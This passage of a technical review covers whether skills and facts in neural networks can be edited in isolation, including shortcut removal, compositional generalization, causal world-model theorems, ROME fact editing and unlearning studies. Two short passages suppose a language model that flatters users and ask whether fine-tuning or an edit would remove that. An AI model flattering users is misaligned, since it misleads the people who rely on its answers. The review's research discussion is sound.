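| Blond or other hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

This roughly matched the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. In the hair task, the shortcut was gender, since only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men.

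This result supports the idea that a local change in the world needs only a local change in the network. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the contributions of two features to the output simply add, someone editing the network can reduce one without changing the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues later found that the group of layers that needs retraining depends on the kind of shift, which also fits the idea.

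The method has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a digit in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. Both halves predicted the label. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks relied on it and scored 0% on images with mismatched halves. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well when it was a car or a truck. A shortcut that never fails in training may keep a network from learning a difficult feature well enough for a new last layer to recover it.

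Retraining the last layer also changes some preferences only partly. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, one image classifier followed shape 21.4% of the time before retraining and 34.0% after. A network trained from the start on images with misleading textures reached 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

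### Why fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place

The new last layer for the bird task learned from pictures in which the bird and background did not match. Developers, however, may have only examples where the shortcut is absent. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on such examples removes a network's reliance on a shortcut.

They define mechanisms by a network's behavior rather than by its parts. Two networks use the same mechanisms if they are *invariant* to the same changes in the input, which means those changes do not increase their errors. A network that depends on a picture's background and one that doesn't therefore use different mechanisms, even if both score perfectly on ordinary pictures.

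To control the shortcut, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the position of the box indicated the class. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows accuracy on four versions of the test images. In the last version, the box indicates one class but the photograph comes from a random one, so a high score means the network relies on the box.

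| Method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean images but still relied on the box whenever one appeared. Retraining the last layer helped only somewhat. This is probably because no image in the clean set had a misleading box, so relying on boxes never caused an error during retraining.

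Lubana and colleagues relate this failure to the positions of the two networks in the space of possible weights. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they tested the mixtures

(1 − t) × θ₁ + t × θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

If the error never rises above the weighted average of the errors at the two ends, the networks are *linearly connected*. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two networks must use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected even after their neurons are reordered. They proved this only for a simple network with one hidden layer, but their experiments supported it.

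Gentle fine-tuning usually left the network linearly connected to its starting point, and the shortcut remained. But it did change the mechanisms of a network that had seen a correct box in every training image, because that network had learned nothing that worked on clean images. Larger training steps could break the connection and remove the shortcut, but they are also likely to damage useful features from the original training.

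*Connectivity-based fine-tuning* deliberately breaks the connection. It trains for three things: correct answers on clean images, a high error at points on the line back to the original weights, and similar average activations for each class with and without boxes. It therefore needs images with the shortcut as well as clean ones. In the CIFAR-10 test, it removed almost all reliance on the box, and accuracy on clean images was only 1.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The shortcut was thus separately modifiable on these images, though one would have concluded otherwise from ordinary fine-tuning alone. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy was 42.7% without the shortcut and 65.0% with it, so the network still used it to some extent.

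These are small image classifiers with artificial shortcuts, but the same problem could arise with a language model that flatters its users. Fine-tuning on honest answers to neutral questions might leave the flattery in place, because those questions give the model no occasion to flatter. The developer would need to both fine-tune and test the model on questions where the true answer differs from the one the user hopes to hear.

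### What an agent must know to handle every shift

All these experiments test one shift at a time. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what follows if an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, does well under a very large set of shifts. They proved that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment. The theorem has these assumptions:

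- The agent makes a decision that does not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- At least some shifts change which decision is best.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and makes the best decision under every *local intervention*. Such an intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, for example by setting it to a constant. The agent must also handle every random mixture of these interventions.

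Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions reveal the full causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its score. The exceptions are environments whose numbers balance so exactly that some variable never affects the expected score.

The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. For example, suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a patient will have a fever. A drug causes fever with an unknown probability p. An investigator tells the agent that each patient gets the drug with probability q, and otherwise gets a treatment that rules out fever. The chance of fever is then q × p, so the best prediction switches from "no fever" to "fever" when q × p passes 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 5/7, the investigator can infer from that decision alone that p is 0.5 ÷ 5/7, or 0.7.

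Agents that are slightly worse than optimal reveal an approximate causal model. When the shortfall is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the weakest causal links may be undetectable. Letting the agent know the shift does not weaken the result, since coping with unknown shifts requires at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these shifts.

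The demanding assumption is that an agent is robust to every mixture of interventions on every variable. DomainBed tests for far less. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model.

In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a related result for changes of goal instead of environment. An agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions will do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended this result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

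### Learning a cause without giving it its own part

Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's decision rule "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who can ask the agent what it would do under enough shifts can reconstruct the model. Their theorem applies to any kind of agent, so it doesn't show how the agent stores what it knows.

Two agents can give the same answers but store what they know differently, as did the two networks that predicted a sliding block's acceleration. Suppose one agent stores p = 0.7 and multiplies it by q, while another has a table with a separate answer for each value of q from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. If a new version of the drug causes fever with a probability of only 0.6, the best prediction switches at q = 5/6. An editor can correct the first agent by changing only p, but must change 12 answers in the second agent's table, from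 q = 0.72 to q = 0.83.

World models are networks that predict how an environment will change. Evidence from trained world models suggests that they can predict well without such separation. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes these models' internal variables as often entangled and only weakly aligned with causes. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without an explicit causal graph on matched data. When the models' input covered the whole environment, the graph gave no direct advantage, even on unfamiliar data. It helped when the input covered only part of the environment or when the layout changed.

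Richens and Everitt point to a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Li and colleagues studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers altered the network's activations to represent a different board, and its predictions changed to fit the new position, even when that position was outside the training data. But the edit changed only the network's representation of the board and left the rules it applied the same. A developer who wants to change a model's values needs to edit something more like a rule, such as Othello's rule for capturing pieces, while leaving the other rules intact.

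## Testing new combinations of learned skills

A network that keeps its skills in separate parts should be able to combine those skills in ways that did not appear in training. Researchers test for this by training a network on some combinations of familiar elements and testing it on the others. Success on the new combinations is called *compositional generalization*.

Suppose a network has to name the color and the shape in each picture, and its designers divide the nine possible pictures like this:

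| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Test |
| Blue | Test | Training | Training |
| Green | Training | Test | Training |

Every color and every shape appears in two training combinations, but no training picture shows a red triangle. If one part of the network recognizes color and another recognizes shape, a red triangle should be as easy to identify as any other picture. If the network has instead memorized the six training combinations, it has no stored answer for a red triangle. Training may even have taught the network that red shapes are never triangles, because every red picture was a square or a circle.

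### Early failures in language

The best-known early tests, SCAN (2018), CFQ and COGS (both 2020), used language. In COGS, networks translated English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made errors when it was the object, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

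*-CFQ* (2020) extended one of these tests and found that more training data kept reducing errors, but new combinations stayed hard at every training size. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters, in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), fine-tuning larger models either brought no gain or made results worse. Putting examples in the prompt worked better as models grew, but still not as well as fine-tuning smaller models.

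### Variety matters more than quantity

Image classifiers make it easier to control which combinations a network has seen. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used pictures with two labeled properties, such as color and digit. Each property had n values, and the network saw each value paired with k values of the other property. The grid of colors and shapes has n = 3 and k = 2.

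At that size, networks trained from scratch were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on new ones. Accuracy at recognizing digits, for example, fell by about 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17%. The researchers used the test pictures to choose the best point in each training run, so stopping too early or too late does not explain the failures.

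Drops of 60 to 80% remained even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations. But that experiment used k = 1, so each color appeared with only one shape or digit, and a network could get both labels right from color alone. No number of extra pictures of those combinations would reveal the mistake. Increasing the number of values or combinations did help.

A robotics experiment fits this pattern but is harder to interpret. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned a third of the possible commands, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. When the vocabulary shrank from 17 words to 11, success on new commands fell from 85.1% to 29%. The smaller vocabulary also cut the number of training commands from about 60 to 16, so this comparison can't separate the effect of less variety from the effect of fewer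 training commands.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) were more optimistic about scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built each task by adding together a few modules, each a matrix of weights, from a common stock. Given a description of the task and an input, a network had to produce the correct output. Networks did better on held-out tasks when they were larger or had trained on more tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, sufficiently large networks accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks.

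The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, because Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations rather than more examples of old ones. Redhardt and colleagues also found that performance dropped noticeably if a few modules appeared only rarely. Increasing model size alone may not help much. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' suggestion on visual puzzles and found no significant gain from increasing model size from 1 million to 25 million parameters, though that is a narrow range.

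Redhardt and colleagues also proved that, for a given precision, a network can handle all such tasks using a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing every combination takes exponentially more capacity. This difference favors learning the shared structure, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### When features add up

Two small networks show what a network needs to handle a combination it has not seen. Each has a layer of two neurons, and the table gives the neurons' activations.

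| Picture | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Red circle (held out) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |

A readout trained on the first three pictures can learn to answer "red" when the first number is above 0.5. This rule works on the red circle in the first network, where the effects of color and shape add, but it fails in the second. The second network still encodes color, because the rule "red if the first number plus half the second is above 0.7" is correct for all four pictures, but the three training pictures give no reason to prefer that rule.

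The same difference affects editing. Adding (1, 0) turns a blue square into a red square in both networks. In the first network, it also turns a blue circle into a red circle. In the second, adding it to a blue circle produces (1, 1), which is not how that network represents a red circle.

Uselis and colleagues saw both kinds of representation as they increased the variety of the training data. When they trained on fewer than 10% of the combinations, the features were poor and accuracy on new combinations was no better than guessing. At 25 to 75% of the combinations, a readout trained on all of them could recover both properties perfectly, but accuracy on new combinations was only 60 to 80%. Above 75%, the features were nearly additive, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets.

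They then proved that if features add exactly, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. In the grid of nine pictures, the network's vector for the missing red triangle must be

red triangle = red circle + blue triangle − blue circle

and all three pictures on the right are in the training set. The proof also assumes that the vectors for different values are as independent as possible, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of values grows.

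The training combinations also have to be connected through shared colors or shapes. Suppose a network sees red and blue only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars. Adding the same vector to the network's vectors for "triangle" and "star" and subtracting it from those for "green" and "yellow" leaves the sum of color and shape unchanged for every training picture, but changes the sum predicted for a red triangle. The training data therefore don't determine how the network should represent a red triangle. Redhardt and colleagues proved a similar result for their tasks, and their networks did worse when the training combinations were not connected.

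A later proof works in the other direction, deriving structure from success. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) considered properties with two values each and a linear readout trained on fixed features. They required the readout to classify every combination correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it had learned from. One permitted kind of training set has a starting combination plus one variant for each property, like the first three pictures in the table.

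Under these conditions, the features must combine by addition, and the step that changes one property must be at right angles to the step that changes any other. Someone could then edit the color represented in that layer without changing the readout for shape. This is the closest link between the combination test and separate modifiability, but the requirement of identical probabilities is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization.

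They also proved that a layer needs at least as many dimensions as there are properties that can combine freely. Three properties can share two dimensions only if some of their combinations never have to be read correctly.

Large pretrained vision models only partly meet the conditions. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, adding one vector per property explained 40 to 60% of the relevant variation in the features, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The steps for different properties had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Correcting for a cosine of 0.1 between two properties makes an edit only half a percent longer. Models whose features were closer to a sum of one vector per property also did better on new combinations, though better training could explain both.

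A network given its inputs in separate pieces may not keep them separate. Redhardt and colleagues gave some networks a description with one number for each module. In the networks that failed on new tasks, a linear readout could no longer recover those numbers from the deeper layers.

### Binding words to their roles

If a model just added its vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks represent word order with *tensor products*, which combine a vector for each word, the *filler*, with a vector for its position, the *role*.

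Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), with (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. "Cats" as subject gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), while "dogs" as object gives (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), with the subject in the first column and the object in the second. Swapping the animals gives (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences are now different. The full formula is

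representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. After that step the columns are no longer visible, but a network can still recover what they held.

The researchers chose a set of roles and fitted the formula to a network's vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the later computation still gave the right answer. In seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they studied the vector at the period that ends a sentence. A separate decoder could reconstruct simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" without error from both this vector and the formula's version of it.

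That result shows how the models represent the information but not whether they use it. To test this in one model, GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors in every layer for every token that varied between prompts. On six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

They also changed single pieces by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. For example, they changed 3 to 8 inside the model's representation of "−2 + 3 × −4", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. This type of edit worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Averaged across 31 types of edit, the model responded as if it had received the altered input 90.3% of the time.

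Each edit shifts every number in a vector by a precise amount. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's vectors. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens, because information about structure had spread to those vectors.

These edits show that the contents of a prompt can be modified separately. Like the edits to the Othello board, they do not change the model's rules. GPT-OSS multiplied a different number in the same way.

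### Compositional inside, unreliable outside

The hedgehog errors are puzzling because networks seem to combine words and roles systematically, rather than storing a separate vector for each pair, such as "hedgehog as subject". McCoy and colleagues tested whether their formula merely memorized a list of such vectors by leaving some pairs out when they fitted it. For instance, they fitted it without any examples of the letter C in third position, although the network it was imitating had been given such examples. The formula still predicted the omitted pairs well above chance for almost every network, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS among the exceptions. It could not have done so if the vectors for different pairs were unrelated.

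They suggest as an explanation that a network may develop this structure only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They give the example of word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word. Its vectors approximately satisfy "king − man + woman = queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, even though the vectors for all the familiar words would still fit the pattern.

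McCoy and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and language models are much more complicated than a table of words. If the hypothesis is right, an edit could work on every familiar combination a developer tries and still fail on a new one.

### Skills need practice together

The two recent studies below test whether a reasoning model that has mastered individual skills can combine them. Both use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

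In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a language model 24 functions that transform strings of text. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions to chains of three functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains. The table shows accuracy on new chains of four functions.

| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
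|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Chains of three functions | 42.6% |

Practice on chains also improved the model's performance on single functions, even though it had never trained on them alone. Kong and colleagues then removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data. Putting the functions back on their own did little for longer chains, but putting back chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy.

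The same was true of *routing*, the rules that determine which earlier results a step should use. Csordás and colleagues had also pointed to routing to explain why a network learned addition twice.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations transferred poorly to sequences, while training on sequences mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. In the hardest task, the model had to work on separate branches and merge the results. All the models were almost perfect on its single steps, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those steps soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as problems grew longer. Sequences give a model more practice per problem, which could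 explain some of the overall difference but not this failure.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each step right has only a 55% chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake. The middle of a long task also involves situations that single-step training rarely includes. Conversely, a model that usually completes the whole sequence must usually get the first step right.

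He and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small test of models that call software tools, but the main experiments used artificial tasks and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments show that a model can have each skill but be unable to combine them, so failure on a combination is weak evidence that the skills are entangled.

### Building in modules or training for invariance

Designers can also give a network separate parts from the start. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with invariance, which many methods for handling distribution shifts aim for. They trained networks on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six distortions, such as blur, noise or rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six distortions.

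One network was trained in the ordinary way, and another learned to produce similar activations for the same picture under different distortions. The modular network had a separate module for each distortion, trained to turn the activations for a distorted picture back into those for the clean one. For a picture with both blur and noise, the researchers switched on the blur and noise modules in turn.

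The modular network had the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison, while training for invariance was only slightly better than ordinary training. On handwritten characters, networks that responded more similarly to the single distortions were no better at handling combinations of them. A network can therefore learn to ignore blur and noise separately without learning to ignore them together.

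But the researchers told the modular network which distortions each picture contained, which gave it an important advantage. Its results also varied widely between training runs, mostly because of where in the network the modules went. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and based their main charts on the run they found most instructive. In another run, the modular network did substantially worse on faces. Modules can help when the designer already knows what the parts should be, but we can't infer much from that about whether ordinary training would find those parts.

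### From combining skills to editing them

Even a perfect score on new combinations doesn't show how the network stores its skills. The network with duplicate adders, for instance, could handle new pairs of sums. A model might also combine addition with every kind of word problem and still lose the ability to solve them when someone removes addition, because that ability depends on it.

The proof about additive features has a similar limit, since it covers only the layer that the readout uses. The same earlier weights may detect both color and shape. Steering color in the later layer could then leave shape unaffected, while deleting the weights that detect color would also damage shape detection.

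A network may fail on a new combination because it entangled the skills, because it never learned one of them properly, or because it has had too little training in passing results between them. Developers can narrow down the cause by testing each skill alone and then training the network briefly on a few combinations. If performance on the other combinations improves quickly, the network had probably already learned the skills. Developers still need an ablation or an edit to show that they can change one skill without changing the other.

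Editing a model can itself create a new combination. Suppose a model has nearly always flattered users who were upset. If an edit removes the flattery, the model's later layers have to process an upset user together with a candid answer, which they have rarely done. If the two features combine additively, the edit may work as well with upset users as with calm ones. If they don't, the model could become cold or confused, or it could go on flattering. A developer can check by using some combinations of topic and mood to find the edit, then testing it on others.

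## Editing a stored fact

Researchers have tested targeted edits most thoroughly on facts. A fact has a standard prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and one right answer. A tester can easily check whether an edit worked and list similar facts that should stay the same. Facts should therefore be among the easiest things to edit cleanly.

### Rank-one editing step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, *rank-one model editing*, or ROME. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block as a lookup table. The block's neurons produce a *key*, a vector that identifies the subject, and the matrix turns it into a *value*, a vector that carries stored information about the subject. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention heads.

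To find which blocks matter, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It uses the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, instead of a second prompt. The noise usually stops the model from giving the right answer. They then restored one activation from the normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, which is called the *tracing effect*.

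In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one middle layer's activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name. They then edited one such block:

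1. Form the key k. Place the subject's name after 50 short random texts, run the model on each, and average the vectors that enter the second matrix at the name's last token.
2. Find the new value v. Use gradient steps to search for a block output that produces the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Update the matrix W so that it turns k into v:

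new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The added term is a rank-one part that reads the direction C⁻¹k and writes the difference between the new and old values. Of all the updates that turn k into v, this one causes the smallest total squared error on the other stored pairs. It still affects them. For any other key q, the output changes by

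(v − Wk) × (qᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose keys have two dimensions and are spread evenly in all directions, so that C is the identity matrix. For keys of length one, the fraction is then the cosine of the angle between q and k. Let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let the edit change the value for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 5).

| Key | Cosine with the edited key | Old output | New output | Share of the change |
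|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (2, 2.4) | (2, 5.4) | 60% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 0% |

If the second key belongs to another tower in Seattle, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris will also shift the output for that tower partway toward Paris. A different C can prevent this. If the Wikipedia sample contained only the first two keys, equally often, the formula would leave the second key's output unchanged. But the third key's output would then shift by 75% of the edit in the opposite direction. With more keys than dimensions, an edit can spread the interference differently but can't always remove it.

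### Where tracing points and where edits work

On average, the middle layers had the largest tracing effects and were also the best layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is also true for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an update over several layers, work well when they edit layers 4 to 9 of this model. But tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

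The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, including layer 6, its default. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, the correlation at layer 6 should have been positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little left to explain. However, the result also held for scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects, for a second dataset, for GPT-2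 XL, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations.

Perhaps inserting a false answer was the wrong test, since tracing measures how a model recovers the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks:

- restoring the answer that the model gave when the subject was noisy
- erasing the true answer
- making the true answer more likely
- forcing the true answer when the subject is noisy, which closely imitates tracing

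"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, predicts which layers are best to edit. It compared edits made with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Once the choice of layer was accounted for, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. It helped most in fact forcing, where the model is edited to give the original answer even when noise obscures the subject. That task has little practical use, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

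Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information about a subject builds up gradually across layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this somewhat puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters. They also argue that tracing finds where a model carries information while it runs, whereas an editor needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Tracing did correctly identify the last token of the subject's name as the best token to edit. The experiments cover only short factual prompts and fairly small models.

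Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness, which is closer to a value. They began with a published method that picks the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

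The evidence disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many edits to random heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of these five had activations that distinguished true answers well. The original comparison had only shown that a crude edit works better in some places than in others.

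### Erasing knowledge from a known place

Tracing might simply be a poor way to find facts. To rule this out, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) stored knowledge in a known set of neurons before trying to erase it. *Unlearning* means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. The researchers taught two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about invented authors. They first taught each model the answers it should keep, then taught it the answers to be erased by training only the output weights of a random 10% of its MLP neurons. Finally, they tried to erase those answers by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

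Changing the right neurons gave no significant advantage over changing the wrong ones for any of four unlearning methods in either model, with every p-value above 0.3. For example, one method scored 0.593 for balancing forgetting against retention with the right neurons and 0.586 with the wrong ones. In a separate comparison without planted knowledge, changing random neurons worked slightly better than changing those picked by three published localization methods.

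A later study found a benefit that this test may have missed. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights by the probability that one of them showed stronger signs of editing than a weight outside the set. The best of three existing methods suppressed the details well but scored only 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

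Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked again for the erased ones. Email addresses resurfaced least often after the edit to the right weights, but for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, the best existing method worked equally well. The edit to the right weights also used a different training objective, so its advantage may not come entirely from editing the right weights.

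These results are compatible if changing other weights can hide knowledge without removing it. Lee and colleagues measured what the models produced directly after unlearning, and Boglioni and colleagues also measured what knowledge returned after more training. The earlier paper *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a reason to expect this difference. It proposes editing the layers that look up a fact instead of those that later extract the answer, because an attacker may find another way to extract a fact that the model still looks up.

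Knowing where knowledge is stored also doesn't guarantee that an edit there will spare other knowledge. That depends on how much the two overlap. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with six small language models trained on Wikipedia. They varied how distinct biology was from other subjects across the models, using a training method that separates chosen knowledge. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model. The methods used no information about how the models had been trained.

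At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most separated models under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. This is fairly direct evidence that entanglement causes side effects, although the special training may also have changed other properties of the models.

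### Five checks on an edit

An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should pass at least five checks:

- *Paraphrases:* the model gives the new answer however someone words the question.
- *Unrelated facts:* other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle.
- *Logical consequences:* the model places the Space Needle in France.
- *Many edits in sequence:* the new answer survives thousands of later edits.
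- *General ability:* the model still reasons and writes as well as before.

Meng and colleagues tested the first two on thousands of false facts. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more likely than the old one. For similar subjects, the old answer had to stay more likely. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
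| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on both checks. The choice of comparison facts matters. On another dataset, where they were picked at random, even ordinary fine-tuning seemed to do almost no harm.

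Editing methods do much worse in more realistic tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that earlier tests often gave the model the correct answer's previous tokens as it answered, and cut off its output at the correct length. When they let Llama-2-7b-chat answer ordinary questions freely, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME did better than most, but with Llama-3-8b its success still fell from 98.7% to 69.1% on the edited questions and from 86.5% to 57.0% on paraphrases.

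Edits may also attach a word to a name without changing what the model represents about the subject. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine methods to change facts such as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, from French to English. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer at least 95% of the time. But it also gave the new answer to 67 to 77% of negated prompts, for example completing "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". A negated prompt has no single right answer, so some of these errors might occur without an edit. The reverse test provides stronger evidence. After edits stating that the language is *not* English, the model still answered "English" to the ordinary prompt, and it made such errors 76 to 86% of the time.

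On a different dataset, fewer than 9% of the negated prompts produced the new answer, though the edits also worked less often there. Liu and colleagues then asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the new facts were true. On the first dataset, the model gave the new answer to the ordinary prompt 65 to 94% of the time, depending on the method, but classified the same statement correctly only 27 to 37% of the time.

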